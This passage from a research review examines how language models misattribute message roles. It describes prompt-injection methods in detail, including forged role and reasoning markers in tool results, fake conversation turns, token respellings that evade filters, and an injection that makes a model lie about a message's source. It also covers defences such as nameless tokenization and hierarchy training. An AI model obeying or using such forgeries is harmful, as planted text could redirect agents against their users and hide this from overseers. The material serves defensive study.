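A direct test would change the activations while keeping the text the same. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, although it uses "role" to mean whether the model should treat a passage as an instruction or as data. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts around the same words, such as a request to carry out a sum and a request to summarise a note containing that sum. They took the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data as the role direction. Probes could tell the two kinds of prompt apart even when the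 researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks, with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The main experiment used two prompts, one that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator. The researchers took the second prompt's activations and replaced only the component along the role direction with its value from the first. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, while replacing everything except that component switched it in 4–7%. Replacing the role component in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, even though probes could already read the role there. So being able to read a signal in a layer doesn't necessarily mean the model is using it there.

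This result is weaker evidence about roles than the percentages make it seem. Both prompts were genuine instructions from the user, so a direction that encoded only the difference between instructions and data should have had almost the same value in each. If swapping it turns a calculator request into a weather request, the direction must carry other information by those layers, such as which word comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts differ in more than role.

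In another experiment, the researchers pushed a token's activations back when they went further in the instruction direction than on harmless prompts. This reduced attack success on Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% in a controlled test, without affecting ordinary tasks. In a test with six tools, it cut the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy with harmless arguments hardly changed. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the effect in the controlled test was too small to distinguish from chance.

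Other attempts have found less. Leong pushed activations along source directions in seven open-weight models, and in 1,895 trials this never changed whether a model mentioned a tool.

Part of the difficulty is knowing which direction to change. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three standard methods to find a direction that predicts whether a model will follow the system or the user. The methods reached peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, but the directions they found were geometrically different. According to the paper, this accuracy is unsurprising, because a model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must represent the difference somewhere. A probe can therefore predict behaviour accurately without identifying the part of the computation that produces it. The missing experiment for reasoning is to lower a forgery's CoTness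 inside the model without changing its words, and see whether the attack fails.

### Asking models who said what

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Edelman and colleagues' test, "Who Said What", works through an ordinary interface. They load a conversation into the model's context, pick a few words that occur only once, and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" with the true answer.

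The test has two versions, each with a single misleading cue. In the misleading-content version, the researchers combine the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one message, with no boundaries between them. A user's request may then sit in the middle of a tool result, where only its wording suggests that a user wrote it. In the fake-structure version, they fill every message with random web text, so that the content gives no clue to the sender, and add typed imitations of role markers inside a message.

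The misleading-content version is similar to the tomato test, in which Ye and colleagues put a whole conversation inside one user message. If style always decided the role, every model should fail the misleading-content version. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely did, but it failed on fake structure. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake structure did.

An attacker who only imitates a user's way of writing would therefore do better against GPT-5.4, while one who types convincing markers around bland text would do better against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Edelman and colleagues say their strongest attacks succeed because they combine both cues, so they work whichever one a model relies on.

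The comparison is rough. For each model, the researchers tried several kinds of imitation marker and reported the most effective one, which raises the fake-structure scores. The results also depend on the wording of the question, and the researchers warn against taking them to mean that a model always uses the same mixture of cues.

What a model says about the source of a message may also differ from the role it acts on. In a separate test on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the models at first misattributed a passage exactly when it came from an injection that had fooled them. Edelman and colleagues then added a line to the injection telling the model to say, if asked, that everything came from a tool. After that, Gemma misattributed almost none of the injected passages and Qwen only 25%, although the researchers' own probes still detected the confusion every time.

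### Why training doesn't settle on the right cue

In ordinary conversations, a model can identify the speaker from the content, from anything that looks like a marker, or from the genuine markers alone. These methods give nearly the same answers, so training does little to favour the last, which is the secure one. Edelman and colleagues formalised this with a small transformer whose weights they could set by hand.

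In the content version, each token x has a score:

ℓ(x) = log(D_user(x) / D_tool(x))

D_user(x) and D_tool(x) are the frequencies of token x in user messages and tool results. The score is positive for tokens more common in user messages and negative for tokens more common in tool results. The model averages the scores of nearby tokens and infers the role from the sign of the average. An attacker can therefore make the model treat text as a user's by choosing words that are more common in user messages.

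In the structure version, the model finds the latest message opening and reads the role name after it. A setting called η controls how much an imitation opening counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (treated like a real one). Edelman and colleagues prove that at η = 0 the model always identifies the true role, up to a maximum length. They also show that, on any conversation without imitation markers, every value of η produces identical internal activations and role scores. Training on such conversations therefore can't favor one value over another.

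They also trained small transformers to find out which method would emerge. Most of the initial training text had no speaker labels, and the rest had labels made from ordinary tokens, like the transcripts and scripts in web text. The researchers then trained the models on conversations with genuine special tokens. The models learned to track speakers almost perfectly, but they relied mainly on content and failed when a tool result contained user-like words. Further training on such cases fixed that weakness but made the models rely on structure, so they accepted imitation markers that they had previously ignored.

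A similar experiment on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, suggests that the weaknesses to misleading content and to fake markers are largely separate. Before the extra training, the model got every misleading question in "Who Said What" wrong. Training against misleading content raised its score to 100% on new examples of that kind, but left it at 0% on imitations of its own markers and 36.2% on other fake markers. Training against fake markers produced scores of 100% on fake markers and 0% on misleading content.

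Forged reasoning fits this account well, although Edelman and colleagues mostly studied imitations of users. In ordinary use, text that sounds like a model's reasoning is nearly always its reasoning. A model can therefore recognize its reasoning by how it sounds throughout training, and be wrong only when an attacker imitates it.

### Position, role and label

An instruction's source usually determines where it appears, which role's markers surround it and how the text describes its origin, so an experiment that changes the source changes all three. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied each separately while keeping the instruction's wording fixed. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the operator, the workspace settings, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different way of capitalising the field names in a file. A program checks which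 instruction the model followed. The researchers collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families.

Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72–95% followed the first when both lines were in one message, but only 23–63% did when the lines were in separate messages. A boundary between messages therefore affects which line a model follows, even when both messages have the same role.

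The effect of the role depended on the model. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 followed the instruction only 6–17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 followed it 12–42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which received the instruction in a developer message, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained those models to rank developers above users, but Laddha and colleagues caution that the families also differ in chat format and other respects.

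The researchers also compared a genuine system or developer message with a user message that had the operator's label typed above the same words. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the labelled user message worked better in every model, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instruction's position, because the templates also put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, so using the genuine role moved the instruction next to them. In formatting tasks, which didn't use those tools, the genuine role's disadvantage disappeared.

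On gpt-oss, a genuine role sometimes gave an instruction a clear advantage. When the operator's instruction came last, the model followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, but only 54–63% if it was labelled text in a user message. This is some evidence against the claim that markers barely influence these models. Ye and colleagues found that a genuine system marker had almost no effect on Systemness once the text appeared 100 tokens into the stream, but here a genuine marker late in the conversation changed which instruction the model followed in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

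The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Laddha and colleagues used the developer role and short commands, while Ye and colleagues used the system role and a standard opening statement. A model may also act on a marker through a signal that the Systemness probe doesn't measure. Style had little effect in Laddha and colleagues' experiment because the competing lines were equally plain. Markers must have some effect on neutral text, or Ye and colleagues could not have trained their probes on it. Their tests show that a strong style can outweigh that effect.

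### Style or structure?

Edelman's team and Ye's team both conclude that models combine several signals an attacker can copy, and that the genuine marker doesn't reliably override them. Their accounts are closer than Edelman's team makes them sound by describing Ye's team as believing that models judge roles by style alone. Ye's team also counts position and plain statements of origin among the cues, and some of the highest Userness scores in its agent experiment came from imitations of other models' message headers, which are structural cues under the definition Edelman's team uses.

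The two studies differ on whether one cue dominates. Ye and colleagues present style as the main influence on every role except system, and find the same pattern in all four models they probed. But they mostly compared style with genuine markers, seldom with forged ones. Edelman and colleagues tested the two kinds of forgery separately and found that which was stronger depended on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the clearest exception to the style account, since it handled misleading content well. It is also the more recent kind of system, and its developers may have trained it against that sort of attack, as in the toy experiment.

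The evidence about reasoning is narrower than the evidence about users. Ye and colleagues probed models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, but their comparison across models covered user and assistant text, not reasoning. The detailed CoTness results come from gpt-oss-20b, which separates reasoning from the other roles unusually cleanly. "Who Said What" included larger closed models, but its questions were about whether text came from a tool, never whether the model had thought it.

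Probing also assumes that a role corresponds to a direction in the activations. Ye and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that markers, style and plain statements all move the same score, and that the score predicts attacks. But if a model stores part of its judgement in a more complicated form, a linear probe will miss that part. A probe's reliability also depends on its training data. Edelman and colleagues rebuilt the probes from single passages, and even the best of more than 100 versions detected impersonation much less reliably than probes trained on whole conversations made of random tokens. A low CoTness or Userness score may therefore mean that the model has recognised the text as an outsider's, or only that the probe has missed the model's confusion.

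## Do special tokens stop an attacker from forging role markers?

Special tokens are meant to give the model one signal that outsiders can't copy, since only the chat template should be able to insert their reserved ids. This protection can fail in the tokenizer or in the model. The tokenizer may convert an outsider's text into the real reserved id, so the model receives exactly what the template would have sent. Even if the tokenizer encodes the forged marker as ordinary text, the model may still treat it as real.

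Engineers can fix a faulty tokenizer without changing the model, but that won't help if the model follows text that imitates role markers. An experimenter who only sends text to a hosted model and reads the reply can't tell whether the tokenizer or the model failed.

### What forged markers add to an injection

A misplaced marker can make a model drop the request before it. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four small models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation two questions in a single user message. On average the models slightly favoured the first question, but when the researchers inserted an extra user marker between the two, the second took priority 95.6% of the time.

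Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested the same weakness in agents. Their baseline was an ordinary injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result after a line demanding attention. They then put the same words inside the target model's own role markers, so that the opening line looked like a system message and the instruction looked like a user's request. Averaged across six open-weight models, the plain injection succeeded 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo and the version with forged markers 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the two rates were 15.13% and 45.90%.

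They also added to the forgery either a short note of agreement, placed between reasoning markers, or a forged tool call. The table shows the AgentDojo results, with a dash where a model's template has no such markers.

| Model | Plain injection | Forged role markers | With forged reasoning added | With forged tool call added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 66.1% | 69.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
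| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | – | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | – | – |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | – | 19.8% |

Forged reasoning helped attacks on Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 but not on gpt-oss-120b. This may be because the forged note was short and generic, unlike the policy-heavy passages that Ye and colleagues used against OpenAI's models.

In another version, the injection contained a made-up conversation of seven turns in which the assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. On InjecAgent, this attack succeeded about 8% of the time when the conversation was written as plain text, and 52% of the time when role markers around each turn made it look like a conversation that had already taken place.

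Companies don't publish the templates of their closed models, so Chang and colleagues borrowed templates from open ones. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed on AgentDojo, though several borrowed templates worked against it on InjecAgent.

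The researchers ran these experiments through a hosted service whose tokenizer outsiders can't inspect, so the model may have received the forged markers as reserved ids or as ordinary text. When they spelled the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets, the attack's success rate against Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain injection. But the substitution changed both the characters and the ids, so we can't tell which change mattered.

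### Imitations that work as well as a real user

Edelman and colleagues studied only imitations. Their attacker can write any characters into a tool result, but the tokenizer splits the text of any special token there into ordinary tokens, so the attacker can't insert a reserved id. For closed models, this assumes that the providers' tokenizers work as intended.

Their threat model is otherwise permissive. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, a structured text format, which escapes some of the attacker's characters. The researchers switched this off. They argue that this gives the attacker little advantage, because the model can still rely on the genuine special tokens.

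The experiment used over a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's office workspace. In the control runs, the agent finished the user's task and the real user then asked for the malicious one. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task, but the tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which the model had already replied and the user had moved on to the malicious request. Dividing the rate at which the agent carried out the malicious task in the injection runs by the rate in the control runs gives the forged request's influence as a share of the real user's.

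| Model | Asked by the real user | Asked by the forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the planted requests, but this low raw injection rate doesn't show that it resists injection, because it carried out no more of the same requests when they came from the real user. The ratio of the planted rate to the user rate is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model really follows planted requests more readily than the user's.

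They also built a simpler test, which draws the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool to isolate the effect of the impersonation. Some of these tasks would be obviously harmful if an outsider requested them, such as sending a payment to an external account. Forged user messages succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five of six closed models and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this evidence, an outsider can still pass as the user even when the tokenizer keeps every reserved id out of tool results.

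### Most open tokenizers let outsiders write the real marker

When people run a downloaded model themselves, the tokenizer can turn an outsider's text into the ids reserved for special tokens unless someone has configured it not to.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and tested the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load safely. For each model, they rendered sample conversations to find which reserved ids its template writes. They then put the matching characters in a user message and checked whether the same ids came out. All 256 tokenizers produced at least one reserved id from the user's text, which is the behaviour Karpathy had objected to in 2024.

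The usual remedy is split_special_tokens, an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that encodes special tokens in a message as ordinary text. With the option on, an attacker could still forge markers in 56.6% of the tokenizers. The option applies only to tokens that the model's publisher has declared special, and many publishers add the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning to the vocabulary without declaring them special. The tokenizer still converts the text of such a marker into a single reserved id.

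The risk of forgery depends heavily on the publisher. With the option on, attackers could still forge role markers with 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% of the DeepSeek ones, but with none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

A second audit reached a similar result. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the 400 most downloaded chat models, which they grouped by tokenizer behaviour into 67 configurations. The option left at least one tool or reasoning marker forgeable in 33 configurations, covering 255 models. It left a role marker forgeable in only four models.

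With the option on, an outsider usually can't use genuine markers to open a fake user turn, but on many models can still use them to end a tool result early, start another one or open a block of reasoning. This gap is especially serious for forged reasoning, because even a model that ignored every imitation marker would have reason to believe an attacker's false conclusion if it followed a genuine one.

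Serving software doesn't necessarily block forged markers. Zhan and colleagues placed six markers in user messages and tool results on vLLM, and all six reached the model as reserved token ids. Neither audit covers companies' own hosted services, which can reject such strings before they reach the model.

### The same characters with different ids

Qwen3 opens each message with a twelve-character marker. A tokenizer can encode this marker as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both decode to the same text. Zhan and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the reserved id from the effect of the spelling. They fed token ids directly to open-weight models, so they could choose which version each model received.

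Each test came from InjecAgent and paired a user's task with a poisoned tool result. The injection closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and opened a new user turn. The attack succeeded if the model's next step called the tool that the attacker had named. The researchers compared four versions:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers arrive as reserved ids.
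- **Split:** the same characters arrive as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but the researchers break ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces until the token count equals Split's.
- **Plaintext:** the injection has no markers, only role names written as ordinary words.

Matched is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence might disturb a model on its own. Split and Matched have the same characters and the same number of tokens, and differ only in whether the markers keep their ids. With ASR for attack success rate, the gap between them measures what the reserved id is worth to the attacker:

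Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

| Model | Attacker's goal | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
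| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

*The gaps come from unrounded rates.*

The table omits Reserved, which was always within 1.7 points of Matched, so the extra tokens barely affected the attack's success. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, most of that success depended on the reserved ids. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than no markers.

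Qwen3-8B, by contrast, obeyed the split markers almost as often as the real ones. It was sensitive to their exact spelling, and capitalising one letter in each marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points. The model normally reasons before it acts, which helped the attacker when the markers were split. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attack with reserved ids did slightly better than before. The gap between the two attacks for harmful actions grew from 8 points to 50. Apparently the reserved id works on Qwen3-8B without any reasoning, whereas the model has to infer from an imitation that a new turn has begun.

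Deng and colleagues had earlier split the markers on the same model and found no effect. The probability the model gave to the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that near-zero change on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama-3.1 the probability fell by 40 percentage points. They conclude that Qwen3-8B's probabilities were too close to 100% to reveal a difference.

The gap also appears in AgentDojo's longer tasks, where an attack counts only if it achieves its final goal. There the gap averaged 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. These injections often fail even with reserved ids, which limits how large the gap can be. The researchers also built injections using only the tool markers that the Hugging Face option misses. These were much weaker than a forged system turn, but reserved ids still raised their success rate by 9 to 20 points.

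### Where a reserved id gets its force

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence fixed and replaced only the embeddings of the forged markers. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time when they used the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. It succeeded 98.4% of the time with the embedding of the closest ordinary token, as often as with the real marker's, and 96.1% with that of an unrelated special token. On Qwen3-8B, only the embedding of the unrelated special token preserved the full effect.

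The model therefore doesn't need the correct marker, only an embedding that works like one. Changing the forged role from system to user also affected the gap on GLM-4.5 but made little difference on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. On the latter two models, the marker seems mainly to mark the start of a new turn, regardless of who is speaking. A probe trained to tell roles apart could miss such a signal, which may partly explain why Ye and colleagues found that genuine markers had so little effect.

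The preference for reserved markers comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the scores each model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool. All three tuned versions favoured reserved markers over split ones, but none of the base models did. During tuning, reserved markers appear only where a turn actually begins or ends, so the model isn't taught that they can be forged.

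### Markers that have no spelling

An ordinary tokenizer uses one function for two purposes. The template has to be able to write reserved ids, and message text must never produce them. Yang and colleagues separate the two with nameless tokenization, which works in three steps:

1. They copy the tokenizer and empty the table that links the markers' spellings to their ids. No text can now produce a reserved id through this copy.
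2. They render the chat template with placeholders instead of messages, find the markers that the template wrote, and insert their ids directly.
3. They encode everything else, including the messages, with the altered copy.

Nameless tokenization guarantees that no text can produce a reserved id, so an attacker gains nothing by trying unusual spellings of the markers. Of 16,415 altered versions of the markers, 27.3% produced a reserved id with standard tokenizers, 5.1% still did with the Hugging Face option on, and none did with nameless tokenization.

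The method needs no retraining, unlike designs that add a token's source to its embedding, and prompts without an attack produce the same ids as before. Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and warn against calling the tokenizer's inner splitting routine directly. That routine handles the markers correctly, but it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. The researchers also found that emptying the table isn't enough for Kimi-K2, which keeps some reserved ids in its basic vocabulary, so they wrote a stricter encoder for such cases.

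To measure how much protection the guarantee gives, Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The system message described the task, and the user message contained the text to work on. At the end of that text, they added an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a fixed code, and they varied only the markers in front of that instruction.

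| What introduced the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |

Special tokens did little to stop forged user turns. Text that looked like a role boundary raised attack success by 30 points over no marker, and using the reserved ids added only another 7. Most of those 7 points came from one model, Ministral-3-8B. When the instruction was worded differently, the reserved ids gave the attacker no extra benefit on average.

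The improvement for forged tool results is limited to one model, Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. Only two of the five templates have a tool role, and the forgery almost never worked on the other model, Ministral-3-8B, to begin with. But Qwen3.8-27B followed the same instruction 89.9% of the time with no marker at all, so an attacker could leave the markers out.

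Removing the reserved ids, which was meant as a defence, made forged system turns more successful on three models. The largest increase was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that the marker's text remains, now inside the user's live message. With the reserved ids intact, a forged system turn did worse on average than an instruction with no marker. One possible reason is that the forgery ended by opening a new, empty user turn, so the reserved ids placed the instruction in an earlier turn and left the model with an empty message to answer.

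### When the id matters and when the look is enough

Zhan and colleagues found that the reserved id accounts for most of the attack's effect on three of four model families, but Yang and colleagues found that it hardly matters when the system message contains only a task instruction. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the disagreement can't come only from the choice of models. Yang and colleagues also repeated their tests with an extra sentence in the system message telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

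| Where the injection was, on Llama-3.1-8B | Reserved ids | Same text, ordinary tokens | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tool result | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| In a user message | 100.0% | 99.7% | 63.5% |
| In a user message that the model should treat as data | 98.3% | 50.0% | 4.1% |

The difference probably comes from the authority of the surrounding text. A model normally obeys user messages, so an instruction inside one only needs to stand out from the text around it, and anything that looks like a boundary is enough. Tool results lack that authority, as do user messages that the operator has declared to be data. An instruction in either has to appear to come from somewhere else, and on Llama-3.1-8B a reserved id achieves this about twice as often as an imitation.

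If this reading is right, a repaired tokenizer and a warning in the system message work better together. On Llama-3.1-8B, the warning nearly eliminated the plain injection but did nothing against a forged turn with genuine markers. On Ministral-3-8B, the warning cut the plain injection's success rate from 3.0% to zero, but a forged turn still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced that to 23.3%.

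The comparison is limited because the two teams used different forgeries and measured success differently, one by counting tool calls and the other by checking for a code in the reply. With reserved ids, a forged system turn succeeded 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B in one set of tests and 26% in the other, and neither paper explains the difference.

Some models also don't fit the pattern. With or without the warning, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the instruction in at least 98% of cases even without markers, so a better tokenizer couldn't protect it. The closed models that Edelman and colleagues tested often obeyed imitations inside tool results, where Llama-3.1-8B was more resistant. The forgeries in that study contained a whole, realistic conversational exchange, while the fixed-bytes experiment mostly used one standard block per model. The fixed-bytes experiment therefore shows how much splitting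 the markers weakens one particular attack, and splitting them might weaken a better imitation less.

### Filtering and escaping the markers

Instead of changing the tokenizer, a developer can alter untrusted text before tokenization by deleting anything that looks like a marker, replacing it with a placeholder, or rewriting some of its characters. Deletion removes the text that looks like a boundary as well as the special token's id, so it stopped some attacks that nameless tokenization let through. In tests by Yang and colleagues, deletion reduced the success rate of a forged user turn from 99.9% to 74.6%, while nameless tokenization reduced it to 92.8%.

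Filtering also damages legitimate text. The same researchers wrote 200 questions about passages that contain markers, such as a log file that a programmer wants to inspect. The models answered 2.2% correctly after deletion, 23–24% after the other two kinds of filtering, and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. With the standard tokenizer they answered only 8.5% correctly, because copying a genuine marker can end the model's own turn. The passages were artificial, so the results don't show how often real users would run into the problem.

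Randomly altering a tenth of the characters in a forged template is also enough to get past a filter that looks for exact strings. When Chang and colleagues did this, the altered templates still succeeded more often than the plain injection on all three models tested. Two commercial or open prompt-injection detectors lowered the success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they raised an alarm, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

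Some applications escape untrusted text, although nobody planned this as a defence. Handlebars, a common tool for filling in templates, was designed for web pages and by default rewrites characters that have a special meaning in HTML. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested how this affects seven styles of injection, six of which used role markers. The escaping broke every marker built from angle brackets but left intact those made from a name and a colon or from Markdown headings, as well as Llama 2's square-bracket markers.

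In 5,760 trials on four models, escaping helped only when it changed the marker and the model wasn't already obeying nearly every attack. Half of the attacks told the model to abandon its task and output a code. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of these attacks from 56% to 12% when they used Llama 3's markers, but attacks with colon markers always succeeded, with or without escaping. GPT-4.1 mini obeyed 96% of the time without escaping and 94% with it. The other attacks asked for a secret, which GPT-4.1 mini revealed 35% of the time without escaping and 29% with it. Both kinds of attack almost always failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. The default setting therefore protects developers against some markers but not others, and Rashidi notes that the documentation doesn't warn them of this.

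The format of a tool result also affects whether the attack works, with no consistent pattern. When Edelman and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo attack with the usual YAML formatting switched back on, it no longer worked on Claude Opus 5, but on GPT-5.4 the forged user's success rate was still 86.6% of the real user's. With JSON, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5's resistance thus depended on the format, which most developers would choose for unrelated reasons.

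### Ordinary tokens that work like markers

Even a perfect filter for special tokens leaves attackers free to use ordinary ones. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues showed in *MetaBreak* (2025) that attackers can evade the removal of special tokens by replacing them with ordinary tokens that have similar embeddings. In the embedding swaps on Llama-3.1, the model responded to a nearby ordinary token's embedding just as it did to the marker's own, which suggests why this works.

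Zhan and colleagues measured how much such an attacker could recover. They defended four models with an encoder that turns every forged marker into ordinary tokens. They tried six respellings chosen in advance, then searched more than a hundred alternatives per model. They picked the best alternative on one set of cases and tested it on another.

| Model | No defence | Defended, best of six respellings | Defended, best result of the search |
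|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The defence removed about half or more of the attacker's success with the fixed respellings on three of the models. Against the search, it removed between 2 and 12 points. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the winning version replaced each marker with an ordinary token that had a similar embedding. Finding these tokens requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. A tokenizer can't block them as it blocks reserved ids, because ordinary documents use them too.

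## Does training models to rank their sources solve the problem?

Even with a perfect tokenizer, a model must still learn how much weight to give each part of the stream. Developers try to teach this through hierarchy training, which rewards a model for following the more trusted source when instructions conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

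### How OpenAI built the first hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues ranked system messages highest, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it fits the goals and rules set above it. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it, as when the user tells the bot to become a gardening helper. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

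The researchers built training examples for the two cases in opposite ways:

- **Aligned instructions:** They had a model write a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into its parts. They scattered the parts across the ranks and trained the target model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- **Misaligned instructions:** They added a conflicting instruction at a lower rank and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without it.

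For web browsing, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that fooled the first. They planted these injections in search results and trained the first model to answer as though the results were clean. At this stage, they treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% against attacks they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in a system message worked far less well than training. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers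 expected powerful attacks to keep working.

### Where reasoning stands

OpenAI has since changed its ranking. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision of the *Model Spec* placed the document's fixed rules above system messages. The two had previously ranked equally. The table compares the 2024 ranking with the October 2025 text.

| Source of the text | Wallace and colleagues, 2024 | *Model Spec*, October 2025 |
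|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed rules | Not listed | Highest ("root") |
| System message | Highest, written by the app's developer | Second, written only by OpenAI |
| Developer message | Same as system message | Third |
| User message | Middle | Fourth |
| Defaults that context can override | Not listed | Fifth |
| The model's earlier outputs | Below the user, above tools | No authority |
| Tool results | Lowest | No authority |
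| Reasoning | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to this order.

The model's earlier outputs have therefore gone from ranking third to having no authority. That suits a system in which developers can submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Reasoning is harder to place because it isn't one of the five message roles OpenAI lists. The document separately defines a hidden chain of thought as a message that the model generates before its answer and that "is used to guide the model's behavior". Since the assistant generates it, the natural reading is that it counts as assistant text and has no authority.

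Under this wording, the model should rely on its reasoning but not treat it as a source of instructions. That makes sense for genuine reasoning, which should work out what higher-ranked instructions require without adding its own. But it doesn't protect against forged reasoning, which needs no authority because it supplies a conclusion rather than an instruction. Ranking reasoning lower wouldn't help, since it already has no authority.

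### Misreading the source and disobeying the ranking

A model that follows a planted order may have attributed the order to the wrong source, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the order anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which happened from the output alone, because the model does the same thing in both cases.

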